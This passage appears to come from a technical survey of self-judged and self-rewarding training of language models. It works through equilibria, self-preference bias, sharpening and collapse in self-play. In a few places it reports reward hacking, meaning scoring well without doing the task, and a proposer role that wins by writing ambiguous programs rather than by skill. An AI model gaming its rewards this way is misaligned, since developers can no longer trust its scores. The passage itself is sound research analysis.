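Let uₜ(x, y) be the first player's payoff under the judge's preferences in round t. Low regret is still possible, since Hedge's bound doesn't need a fixed matrix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games*, give another algorithm whose regret stays at order √T, up to logarithms, even if an adversary who has seen the earlier rounds picks each new matrix. As long as the payoffs stay opposed, the two regrets add up as before:

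(R₁ + R₂)/T = maxₓ (1/T) Σₜ uₜ(x, yₜ) − min_y (1/T) Σₜ uₜ(xₜ, y)

The fourth line of the original proof fails here because each yₜ is paired with the matrix from its own round. In general, no single matrix gives the same total when x plays the average opponent.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of how much can go wrong. A matrix lists what the second player wins from the first, and it changes halfway through the game.

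| First player's choice | Left, first half | Right, first half | Left, second half | Right, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the first player always mixes evenly, while the second mixes evenly for the first half of the game and plays left for the rest. Both are at an equilibrium in every round, and neither has any regret. The second player's average strategy is 75% left. In the payoff matrix averaged over all rounds, top gives the second player 1 for left and −1 for right, and bottom gives 0 for either. Each player could gain 0.25 in that averaged game by leaving its average strategy, so the duality gap is 0.5. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues conclude in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (2023) that the classical results on average play are "of little use beyond static games".

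Part of the proof survives if the judge doesn't move far. The following bound doesn't come from a published paper, but it takes only one extra step. Pick any fixed judge v, and let d be the average over all rounds of the largest difference between uₜ(i, j) and v(i, j). Replacing uₜ with v changes each of the two averages above by at most d, and v is a single matrix, so line 4 works again. In the game that v judges,

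gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ (R₁ + R₂)/T + 2d

In symmetric self-play, the exploitability of the average policy, measured by a fixed judge, is at most R/T + d. Here R is the player's regret over T rounds as scored by the live judge, and d is the largest gap between the two judges' preferences on any pair, averaged over the rounds. The fixed judge can be the starting model, the final model or an external judge. If it is the starting model, and the live judge's preference on some pair moves steadily from 0.6 to 0.7 while no other preference moves further, d is 0.05.

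Regret is also less meaningful when the judge changes with the player. It compares the player with a fixed strategy under the verdicts the judge actually gave. But if a self-judging model had followed that fixed strategy, its weights would have been different, and so would its verdicts.

### Self-consistent equilibria

Since the judge moves, a developer has to say whose game the policy should solve. Let u_θ be the payoffs when the model with weights θ does the judging, measured as win probability minus one half, and let π(θ) be that model's policy. Call θ a self-consistent equilibrium if

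u_θ(x, π(θ)) ≤ 0 for every policy x

No rival beats a self-consistent policy when the model itself is the judge. The policy can still lose when the starting model or an external judge makes the comparison. If a model rates every comparison a tie, all its policies are self-consistent.

The closest published idea comes from performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. For example, when several navigation apps forecast travel times, drivers choose routes based on the forecasts, and their choices change the travel times. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) defines a performatively stable equilibrium as a set of decisions that is a Nash equilibrium of the game when the data is fixed at what those decisions produce. In self-judged training, the judge's preferences correspond to the data.

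*Stochastic Saddle Point Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Wood and Dall'Anese, 2022) shows that a zero-sum game has an equilibrium point, meaning a pair of strategies that is a saddle point for the data it produces, under three conditions. The strategy sets must be convex and compact, the payoff must be convex for one player and concave for the other when the data are fixed, and the data must change continuously with the players' decisions. A policy stored as a table of probabilities meets these conditions if the judge's preferences vary continuously with it. A neural network generally doesn't, because the payoff isn't concave in its weights.

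### A judge that follows its own answers

Suppose a prompt has one right and one wrong answer. The policy gives the right one with probability p, and the judge prefers it with probability

q = λp + (1 − λ)0.7

The number λ measures how closely the model's judgement follows its own answers. With λ = 0, the judge prefers the right answer 70% of the time, whatever the policy does. With λ = 1, the judge prefers each answer exactly as often as the policy gives that answer.

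Against the current policy, the right answer's payoff exceeds the wrong one's by q − ½. A Hedge update therefore adds η(q − ½) to the log-odds of the right answer, and p rises only while q is above one half. Solving q = ½ gives the starting probability that separates the two outcomes:

threshold = 0.7 − 0.2/λ

| λ | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Every start below 0.5 ends on the wrong answer |
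| 0.5 | 0.3 | Every start below 0.3 ends on the wrong answer |
| Below 2/7 | None | Every start between 0 and 1 ends on the right answer |

With λ = 0.5, a model that starts at p = 0.29 prefers the right answer 49.5% of the time, and one that starts at 0.31 prefers it 50.5% of the time. The first ends up always giving the wrong answer and preferring it 65% of the time, while the second ends up always giving the right answer and preferring it 85% of the time. Both outcomes are self-consistent equilibria, so a test that uses only the model's own verdicts can't show which one is right.

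Self-judgement can also make a decline look like progress. Take λ = 1 and suppose training lowers p from 0.4 to 0.1. The new policy's win rate against the old one depends on who judges:

| Judge | New policy's win rate |
|---|---|
| The new model | 62% |
| The starting model | 53% |
| An external judge that always prefers the right answer | 35% |

If each challenger judged its own match in this game, every policy would lose to some challenger. A model that always gives the right answer would judge itself the winner against every other policy, and so would a model that always gives the wrong answer.

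### Do real models favour their own answers?

Several studies have found that language models favour their own text when they act as judges. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could pick out their own summaries more often than chance. When models were fine-tuned to recognise their own text better, they also came to prefer it more.

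A possible mechanism is familiarity. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that model judges scored text more generously than people did when it had low perplexity, meaning that the judge itself would have been likely to write it. This held whether or not the judge had written it. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of winning answers, which lowers their perplexity. A live judge with this bias would therefore score them higher as training continues, which corresponds to a positive λ.

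A model's preference for its own answers is justified when those answers are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated justified from unjustified self-preference using maths, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. Stronger models were more accurate judges overall, and much of their self-preference was justified. But when a strong model had answered wrongly, it was especially prone to prefer its own answer. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias.

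These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and none measures λ. They compare judges at one moment, whereas λ describes how a single model's verdict on the same two answers changes as training changes its policy. A developer could estimate λ by saving checkpoints, having each one judge a fixed set of pairs, and plotting the verdicts against the probabilities each checkpoint gives the answers. The probabilities would have to change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the judging, or the slope would mix self-preference with real improvement in judging.

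### Bounds for a game that keeps changing

Zhang and colleagues track the players round by round instead of averaging their strategies. Their bounds depend on three measures of change, each of which is zero for a fixed matrix:

- V, the sum of the squared changes in the matrix from one round to the next
- W, the total distance of the matrices from their average
- P, the total distance that the equilibrium moves

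Let Q be V plus the smaller of P and W. If both players use the algorithm, their average duality gap, measured in each round's own game, is at most of order ((1 + Q)/T)^(1/4), up to logarithms, or 1/√T if the matrix never changes. If Q grows in proportion to T, the bound doesn't guarantee that the average gap shrinks over time.

The distance P can be misleading because a tiny change in payoffs can move an equilibrium a long way. In the two-answer game, the equilibrium jumps from always wrong to always right when q goes from 0.499 to 0.501, yet no policy has an exploitability above 0.001 under either judge. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore measure the movement of approximate equilibria instead. They construct games in which the exact equilibria move a total distance of at least T/2 while this new measure is as small as desired. If the new measure and the changes in the matrix both grow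 more slowly than T, almost every strategy pair from the optimistic gradient method is close to an equilibrium of the game in its round.

The condition in these results is circular when the judge is the model being trained. The results treat the changes in the matrix as given, but here those changes depend on how training goes. To show in advance that the judge would soon stop changing, a developer would have to show much of what the theorem guarantees.

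The outcome can also be bad when the judge changes little. If the policy in the two-answer game moves steadily towards the wrong answer, q changes by at most λ in total and the equilibrium of the judge's game is still to always give the wrong answer, so Q never exceeds 1. The bound then correctly implies that play approaches an equilibrium of the current judge's game.

### When players and payoffs evolve together

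Average play can still converge in some games that never stop changing. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues, 2020) analyses a version of rock-paper-scissors from Mai and colleagues (2018). Each move has a weight, and the payoff of one move against another rises with the difference between their weights. A move loses weight while the population uses it more than average, so popular moves become less profitable.

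Skoulakis and colleagues treat the environment as another player. When the population picks the same move as the environment, the population gains and the environment loses. The combined game has a fixed payoff matrix and is zero-sum after one player's payoffs are rescaled. The fourth line of the proof then holds again, because the changes in payoffs are now changes in an opponent's strategy.

Under the replicator equation, in games of this kind with an equilibrium that uses every move, play provably keeps returning close to where it began, for almost every starting point. A suitably weighted sum of the relative entropies from the equilibrium to each player's strategy stays constant. If that equilibrium is the only one, the average strategies converge to it. Returning can take a long time, as in a simulation with 64 players that came roughly back to its starting point within several hundred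 steps but needed more than 100,000 for a closer match.

The theorem needs an environment that works against the players, whereas a self-preferring judge works in their favour. To see the difference, extend the two-answer judge to the three-answer game. It now prefers answer i to answer j with probability

(1 − λ) p(i, j) + λ(½ + ½[x(i) − x(j)])

where x is the current policy and p(i, j) are the original preferences. With λ = 0.2, one self-consistent equilibrium puts 22% on a, 21% on b and 57% on c. But under the replicator equation, the relative entropy to it rises at λ/2 times the squared distance from it, so play spirals outwards. From almost every start it ends with the policy always giving a. By the model's own judgement at that point, c beats a only 48% of the time, so the policy is self-consistent. By the original preferences, c beats it 60% of the time.

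Players' average strategies may not converge even if their payoffs are opposed and the equilibrium is fixed. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021), Fiez, Sim and colleagues multiply the payoffs in matching pennies by a sine wave. Playing heads half the time is always an equilibrium, but the players reverse course when the wave turns negative and end each period where they began. If a player starts at 80% heads and the wave's period is 0.5, the player's average never falls below 55% heads. The players' average payoffs do converge to the value of the game, so a developer who monitored only payoffs wouldn't notice that the average strategies hadn't converged.

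The sine wave is an extreme case because it reverses the winner for half of every period. A judge that changes only the margins can cause the same failure if it changes in step with the players. Suppose the margins in matching pennies are three times as wide whenever the first player favours heads. Under the replicator equation, the players still follow the same loop, but they move three times as fast while the first player favours heads. The first player therefore favours tails three quarters of the time, and its average strategy favours tails too. A live self-judge is likely to change in step with the policy because both come from the same weights.

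### When the judge reacts weakly

Retraining converges if the judge's reaction is weak enough. In repeated retraining, the developer holds the judge still, trains until play reaches the equilibrium of that judge's game, replaces the judge and starts again. The procedure stops only at a self-consistent equilibrium. Narang and colleagues' proof compares the equilibria y and y′ that result from two starting points z and z′:

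1. If each fixed-judge game is strongly monotone with constant m, moving away from its equilibrium changes the players' gradients by at least m times the distance.
2. Changing the starting point from z to z′ changes the judge, which changes the gradients by at most some constant r times the distance between z and z′.
3. Both y and y′ are equilibria, so the second change has to account for the first. Therefore ‖y − y′‖ ≤ (r/m)‖z − z′‖.

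If ρ = r/m is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two runs closer together, so all runs converge to the only self-consistent equilibrium, wherever they start. For a single learner, the relevant case for symmetric self-play, the condition is that the data's sensitivity to the model must be below the loss's strong-convexity constant divided by its smoothness constant (*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, 2026).

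The plain preference game never meets the condition. Its payoffs are linear, so m is zero, and the theorem has nothing to say even about λ below 2/7, where every start in the two-answer game ends on the right answer. A penalty of strength α for leaving a reference policy supplies the missing curvature. With a uniform reference and a judge held at q, the log-odds of the right answer at equilibrium are (q − ½)/α, so one round of retraining takes p to

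1 / (1 + exp(−(λp + (1 − λ)0.7 − ½)/α))

The slope of this function is at most λ/(4α). Retraining therefore converges to a single policy if λ < 4α.

With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, a model that starts out always wrong is right 48% of the time after one round of retraining, then 79%, then 91%, and settles at 94%. With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, the condition fails and the model has three equilibria, at 0.7%, 50% and 99.3% right. A model that starts anywhere below 50% settles at 0.7%.

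With a reference that gives the right answer 50% of the time, raising α to 0.3 makes the equilibrium unique again for λ = 1, but the player is then right only 50% of the time. If the reference is right 80% of the time, the only equilibrium is 95% right, and if the reference is right 30% of the time, the only equilibrium is 10% right. A weak reaction makes the result independent of the starting policy, but whether the result is good still depends on the reference and the fixed part of the judge's preferences.

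Retraining can fail to settle if the judge reacts strongly against answers the model gives often. Suppose the judge prefers the right answer with probability 0.8 − 0.6p, where p is the probability that the model gives it. Without a penalty, a model that starts at p = 0.2 retrains to always give the right answer. The judge then prefers the wrong answer, so the next round trains the model to always give that one, and the model alternates between the two forever. With small Hedge steps, p would settle at 50%.

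Retraining to equilibrium before every change of judge takes a lot of computation. Narang and colleagues also cover a method that takes one exact gradient step per judge, but their guarantee then holds only if ρ is below about 0.29 and the gradients change smoothly. A relative-entropy penalty violates the smoothness requirement near zero probability. *Multi-agent online learning in time-varying games* (2018) shows that if every game is strongly monotone, players can track a moving equilibrium with an error that depends on how much the games vary. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) looks for other conditions under which repeated retraining converges.

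All these methods ignore a player's influence on its own judge. Narang and colleagues split each player's full gradient into one part for the effect of its decision under the current data and another for the effect of changing the data. A performatively stable equilibrium sets only the first part to zero, while a Nash equilibrium sets their sum to zero. Wood and Dall'Anese point out that the full problem may have no equilibrium even when every fixed-data version has one. For a self-judging model, following the second part would mean learning to judge its own answers more favourably. Developers can avoid training for this directly by treating each verdict as a fixed number, so that no gradient passes through the judge. However, because the player and judge share weights, training the player can still change the judge as a side effect.

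### Frozen, slow and anchored judges

Freezing the judge makes the payoff fixed again, so the theorems from the earlier sections apply. How much this helps depends on the game. In the three-answer game with λ = 0.2 and a uniform start, a frozen copy is not biased toward any answer. It shrinks every original margin by a fifth, which leaves the equilibrium unchanged.

A slowly updated judge falls in between. If the developer replaces it only after the average policy has settled, and uses that policy as the new judge, each replacement is one round of retraining.

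| Judge (λ = 0.2, uniform start) | Final policy (a, b, c) | Exploitability under the original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29%, 14%, 57% (average) | 0 |
| Replaced after play settles | 22%, 21%, 57% (average) | 0.027 |
| Live | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.10 |

Training with a slowly updated judge reaches the same self-consistent equilibrium that training with a live judge moves away from. But with λ = 0.5, the first replacement judge already prefers c to both other answers. The policy then always gives c, even though b beats c 70% of the time under the original preferences. Updating the judge slowly can change which self-consistent equilibrium training reaches, but it doesn't remove any of them.

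In the two-answer game, neither freezing nor slowing the judge changes the result. If the starting model prefers the wrong answer, a frozen copy will train the policy towards that answer as surely as a live judge would. Freezing does prevent a reversal, though. A live judge that starts at p = 0.31 with λ = 0.5 will switch to preferring the wrong answer if a few unlucky samples push p below 0.3, whereas a frozen copy will keep preferring the right answer 50.5% of the time. But a frozen copy also can't improve, so if the model learns to judge better from other training, the policy gets no benefit.

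An external judge can correct a wrong start. Suppose it prefers the right answer 80% of the time and decides a random fraction w of the comparisons, and that both players' payoffs come from the same verdict. The right answer then wins a comparison with probability (1 − w)q + 0.8w. For λ = 1, having the external judge decide a fifth of the comparisons lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.425. For every start to end on the right answer, the external judge must decide more than 62.5% of the comparisons when λ = 1, and more than a third when λ = 0.5.

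The external judge can anchor training only if it is usually right on the prompts the model gets wrong. If it preferred the right answer only 45% of the time on this prompt, then with λ = 1 a model that started out nearly always wrong would not recover, whatever fraction of the comparisons the external judge decided. A program that runs tests or checks a proof can be close to 100% accurate on the tasks it covers, and with λ = 1 it would need to decide just over half the comparisons. For open-ended answers, where self-judgement is most tempting because other judges are hard to obtain, a developer would need human raters or an independently trained model, and would have to check their accuracy on the prompts the model gets wrong.

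## Does self-judged training settle, and on what?

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had one language model answer instructions and score its own answers. They then used DPO to train the model on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers. The judge stayed fixed within each round, and the updated model did the scoring in the next. After three rounds, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, an external test. They report that the model also became better at judging.

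According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and leads to reward hacking, where the model scores well without doing the task well. A follow-up method, Meta-Rewarding, therefore gives the same model a third role, judging its own judgements. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly on mathematics.

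### Sharpening

A model that trains only on its own output can't learn new facts, so any improvement has to come from making better use of the information it already contains. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening. They observe that models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Sharpening shifts probability towards the answers that the starting model rates highest. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, so the target doesn't change during training.

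Their theorems use the simplest possible self-reward, the log-probability of the whole answer under the starting model. A model can easily calculate this number for any given answer, but finding the answer with the highest number is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it quickly for every model. Training can do part of this search in advance. A developer can sample many answers to each prompt, keep the likeliest one and train the model to imitate it. Alternatively, reinforcement learning can maximise the self-reward minus β times the relative entropy to the starting model. If π₀(y) is the starting probability of answer y, the exact solution is

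π(y) is proportional to π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β)

As β shrinks, nearly all the probability goes to the model's favourite answer, meaning the one it is most likely to give.

The number of samples needed depends on how often the starting model gives its favourite answer. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1/π₀(favourite). If the favourite has a probability of 1%, a developer needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to the coverage coefficient. Reinforcement learning that explores deliberately can avoid this requirement if the set of possible models has extra structure.

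Huang and colleagues acknowledge the "tacit assumption" that the most likely answer is a useful one. In their tests on seven models and six tasks, picking the most likely of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. Correct answers to maths problems also tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. These tests required answer keys, although the training signal needed no external judge.

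The assumption can fail even when a model is usually right. Suppose it answers a maths problem correctly 60% of the time, in six wordings with a probability of 10% each, and gives one wrong answer, always worded the same way, the other 40%. The wrong answer is then the most likely text. With β = 1, an exact update raises its probability from 40% to 73%.

### A guarantee for repeated self-rewarding

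Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend this analysis to a judge that changes every round. In round t, the model with policy πₜ does the following:

1. It answers each of n sampled prompts twice.
2. It scores each answer y by its own log-probability, ln πₜ(y).
3. Training fits a new policy so that β times the change in the log-odds between the two answers equals the difference in their scores.
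4. The new policy becomes both player and judge for the next round.

If the fit is exact, each round applies the sharpening formula to the latest policy. Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 widens the gaps between them but never changes their order. For example, if the model answers a prompt with one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% and another wrong answer 25%, then with β = 1 the first wrong answer's probability rises to 46%, 58%, 73%, 89% and 99% over five exact rounds.

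Fu and colleagues track progress with the policy condition number,

κₜ = the average over prompts of 1/πₜ(yₜ*)

where yₜ* is the current model's favourite answer. This is Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient, recalculated each round. It equals 1 for a model that always gives the same answer to a prompt and can be enormous for long answers. If the likeliest token always has a probability of 90%, a 100-token favourite has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. In the example above, κ falls from 2.5 to 1.01.

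A high κ₀ can defeat a single update. Suppose the set of policies that the model can represent has size |Π|. Fu and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the share of prompts on which the updated model gives its own favourite no more than half the time is at least of order

√(κ₀ ln|Π| / n)

If κ₀ ln|Π| is about as large as the number of samples, no algorithm can make that share small. The one-half threshold matters because greedy decoding can miss a favourite answer whose probability is below it.

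For T rounds, the theorem adds two constants. The minimum confidence c is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite on any prompt in any round, including round zero. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up, again over all prompts and rounds. With β of order 1/√n or smaller, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite with probability 1 − δ or less is at most

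(1/(γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

The proof has three steps:

1. After one update, the share of prompts with an unsure model is at most of order √(κ/n), where κ is the condition number before the update.
2. A large condition number requires the model to be unsure on many prompts, or extremely unsure on a few. Step 1 limits this, so the new κ grows only with the square root of the old one.
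3. The condition number therefore approaches a fixed level U, with κ_T ≤ U + q^T(κ₀ − U) and q roughly 1/(1 + √(nc)). Putting this into step 1 gives the theorem.

With 10,000 samples per round and c = 0.01, q is about 1/11, so the starting model's influence fades quickly. The remaining error falls as 1/√n. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding "robustly overcomes poor initialization".

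### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem is about the model's confidence and doesn't establish that its answers are correct. The favourite y_T* is whatever answer the final model is most likely to give, and the bound doesn't refer to a right answer or to anyone's preferences. A model that replied to every prompt with the same wrong sentence would have a condition number of 1 and satisfy the conclusion. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds aren't aimed at an external preference, but they also describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. In the 40%, 35% and 25% example, however, the condition number improves every round because the model is amplifying its bias.

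Even as a result about confidence, the guarantee is weaker than it looks, because more rounds can at most halve the bound. Since c also covers the starting model, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, so the term that decays is never larger than the term that stays. The paper doesn't state this, but it follows from the definitions. For example, with 10,000 samples, c = 0.01, δ = ½ and a favourite always at least twice as likely as the runner-up, the worst possible start is κ₀ = 100. From that start, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 58% after one round, 38% after two and 31% after three, and it never goes below 29%.

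The same inequality means the bound never falls below order √(κ₀/n), the same scaling as the limit for a single update. So the theorem doesn't show that repetition overcomes a poor start. Repetition may still help much more than the theorem guarantees, as it does when every update is exact.

Assuming a minimum confidence in every round assumes part of what the theorem should establish, that training doesn't make the model less confident. For long answers, the constant c can be tiny. If the favourite answer to some prompt has 100 tokens with an average probability of one half per token, c is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the bound gives no guarantee until each round has more than 10³⁰ samples. The margin causes a similar problem because the bound divides by the smallest gap on any prompt, and Fu and colleagues point out that near-ties between answers, unlike exact ties, are not rare.

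The paper has no experiments of its own to support the theorem. It cites earlier studies in which self-rewarding models improved quickly and then levelled off. That pattern is consistent with exponential decay, but also with a judge that could no longer give useful feedback.

### Rewarding agreement

Many developers replace the log-probability with a vote. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model samples a group of answers to each problem, and training rewards those that match the most common final answer. Counting final answers instead of exact texts solves the wording problem above, since the six correct solutions would all be votes for the same answer.

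Suppose the reward for an answer is simply the probability that another sample matches it. Both samples gain when they agree, so the model is playing a coordination game with itself, not a zero-sum game. The minimax theorem doesn't apply, yet training settles more easily than in the three-answer game. Under the replicator equation, with x(i) the probability of answer i,

d ln[x(i)/x(j)]/dt = x(i) − x(j)

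The leading answer keeps gaining probability, so the policy can't cycle. With two answers, the policy changes as it does under the λ = 1 judge from the previous section, but at a different speed.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse what happens when a developer adds a pull of strength s towards the uniform policy, to keep several answers in play. For n possible answers to one problem, they prove three outcomes:

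- If s is below 1/n, almost every start ends with most of the probability on the answer that was likeliest at the beginning.
- If s is above n/(4(n − 1)), every start ends at the uniform policy.
- In between, the starting policy decides which of the two happens.

With ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. At s = 0.05, the leading answer ends with 95% of the probability. Raising the sampling temperature changes only how fast this happens. Hwang and Hwang also prove that an exploration term that treats all answers alike can't change their order. Such a term can keep the right answer among the samples but can't move it ahead of a leading wrong answer.

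To test this on a language model, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. They used the answer key to pick problems so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them, but they did not use it to compute the reward. They counted a problem as collapsed when one answer made up at least 95% of the samples that gave an answer.

In six runs without exploration, 66% to 79% of the eligible problems had collapsed after 200 steps. The average accuracy of a single sample rose from 35% to 48%, about what the theory predicts if the model settles on the answers it favoured at the start, since half of those were right. The accuracy of the majority answer didn't improve.

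They also tried a bonus for rare answers. If the bonus is added to the reward before training divides by the group's standard deviation, the predicted threshold for its coefficient to prevent collapse is 1/ln(G − 1) for groups of G samples, or 0.51 for the groups of eight they used. With a coefficient of 0.6, at most 2% of problems collapsed. When the same bonus was added after the division, where the predicted threshold is 1.38, at least 62% collapsed.

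| Model | One sample is right | At least one of 32 samples is right | Best of 32, chosen by an external scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35% | – | 60% |
| Agreement reward alone | 48% | 56% | 53% |
| With the bonus for rare answers | 37% | 71% | 57% |

The bonus kept more right answers available but eliminated most of the gain in single-sample accuracy. When an external reward model chose among 32 samples, the untrained model did best, because agreement training had discarded right answers that the reward model could have chosen.

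Another of their experiments shows a limit of treating each prompt as a separate game. A model trained on 64 multiple-choice questions at once mostly ended up choosing the same letter for all of them, because every question shared the same trainable weights. For some questions, the leading letter changed after collapse, which can't happen in the theory for a single prompt.

### When the model also writes the tasks

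Self-agreement is riskier when the model also chooses the questions, because it can move towards questions on which agreement is easy. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using different prompts for the proposer and solver roles. The proposer wrote a short Python program with an input, and the solver had to predict what the program would print.

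The experiment varied three things:

- The solver earned its reward either by matching the output of an executor, a program that runs the code, or by agreeing with its own other answers in a group of 16.
- The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's success rate. The success rate came from comparing the solver's answers either with the executor's output or with the output that the proposer itself had claimed.
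- A filter was on or off. When on, it admitted a task to the training pool only if the program ran successfully and gave the same output twice. When off, it admitted anything in a readable format.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a language with 15 operators, where every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer. They ran seven of the eight combinations on both tasks. The starting model scored about 14% on Python and 53% on the integer language.

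| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python | Integer language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | Executor | On | 71% | 61% |
| Executor | Self-agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Its own claim | Self-agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Executor | Executor | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Its own claim | Executor | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Executor | Self-agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Its own claim | Self-agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

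On Python, every run that used the filter learned, and every run without it collapsed. In the third row, the executor was used only to select which tasks counted, not to mark answers, yet the solver did almost as well as when the executor marked everything. Some of the rise from 14% may come from learning the answer format, since training began with a base model. The result also fits Hwang and Hwang's theory, if the answer the model gives most often is usually right on well-defined tasks.

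Without the filter, the two solver rewards failed in different ways. When the reward was self-agreement, all 16 answers converged on the same output, whether or not it was right. Pu and colleagues found that the gap between the solver's self-agreement and its true accuracy reached nearly 1 within about 200 steps, meaning almost perfect agreement and almost no correct answers. After that, ambiguous tasks earned more reward than clean ones, so the reward favoured the bad data.

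When the executor marked the answers, the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output depended on details such as hash randomisation or how Python displays decimals. The executor's verdict on such a program carries little information about the solver's skill. In the fourth row of the table, both rewards come from the executor, so the two roles' expected rewards on any one task add up to 1. Even with opposed payoffs and an external judge, the proposer could win without skill, as in the software-repair game. The filter removes the simplest ways of doing so.

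Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter is sufficient for stability and that no reward is sufficient without it. The integer language is a partial exception to the second conclusion, because solvers marked by the executor stayed near the starting score there without the filter, at 50% and 58% (150 test items each, with a standard error of about four percentage points). Pu and colleagues explain that this language can't produce ambiguous outputs, so the environment itself acts as the filter. But those solvers didn't clearly improve, while all three filtered runs finished at 60% or more, so the filter may still have helped learning. The self-agreement solvers fell below the starting score even in this language, which supports the second conclusion for that reward.

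The paper also reports that a self-agreement solver collapsed faster on Python with a proposer scored by the executor than with one scored by its own claims. It suggests that clean, well-structured programs make it easier for the solver's answers to converge. The evidence is thin, because both runs ended near zero on Python and the paper reports no repeat runs. On the integer language, the run with the executor-scored proposer finished higher, at 38% against 18%.

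### How leaky can the filter be?

Pu and colleagues then let a fraction ε of the failing tasks through, using self-agreement for the solver and the proposer's own claims for the proposer. At ε = 0.05, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the Python validation set barely moved, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Validation accuracy was still 65.1% at ε = 0.20 but fell to 0.4% at ε = 0.40, so a developer who watched only validation scores would have had little warning.

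On a broader validation set that combined several kinds of task, the score at ε = 0.40 was still slightly above the starting level, at 32.9% compared with 31.3%.

Relaxing the filter later didn't help either. When training used the strict filter for 150 steps and then switched to ε = 0.05, accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% with the strict filter throughout. Oddly, the same leak did almost no harm when it was there from the start. Chance differences between single runs could explain part of this.

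For comparison, Pu and colleagues cite a theorem by Rad and colleagues on training with a noisy verifier and a fixed set of tasks. In that setting, learning reverses only when the verifier becomes worse than chance. The leaky filter stays better than chance for every ε below 1, but self-play collapsed at values of ε far below 1. Pu and colleagues suggest that bad tasks lead the proposer to produce more of them. The comparison is loose because the theorem concerns a verifier that grades answers, and no verifier graded the answers in these runs.

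The strict filter also limited the supply of new tasks, with fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entering the pool late in training. Most progress came in the first 160 steps, and the solver stopped improving after about 440 steps, when it had exhausted the stored tasks. Pu and colleagues recommend occasionally adding outside tasks instead of loosening the filter.

They also list a 2025 paper by Shafayat and colleagues, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, among earlier reports of instability in self-rewarding systems.

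### Adding a little human data

R-Zero, a 2025 method by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, uses neither an executor nor human examples during training. A challenger writes questions, a solver answers each one several times, and the solver's majority answer is treated as correct. The challenger's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers match the majority, and it is reduced for repeated questions. This reward pushes the challenger towards questions on which the majority answer is an unreliable label.

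Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, reproduced R-Zero and found that a measure of variety in the questions' wording fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. The measure then recovered, but only because the questions became much longer, which automatically adds new word pairs.

Their own method, R-Few, adds a small sample from a dataset of 232,000 human-written questions and answers taken from the web. The challenger sees up to five of these examples before writing a question, and the solver trains on the examples alongside the generated questions. Training uses only questions that the solver answers correctly 30% to 70% of the time. The scores below are averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

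| Training | External during training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | Nothing that marks answers | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Code executor | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE | Answers from a document collection | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% of the dataset | About 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the dataset | About 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
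| General-Reasoner | All 232,000 human examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

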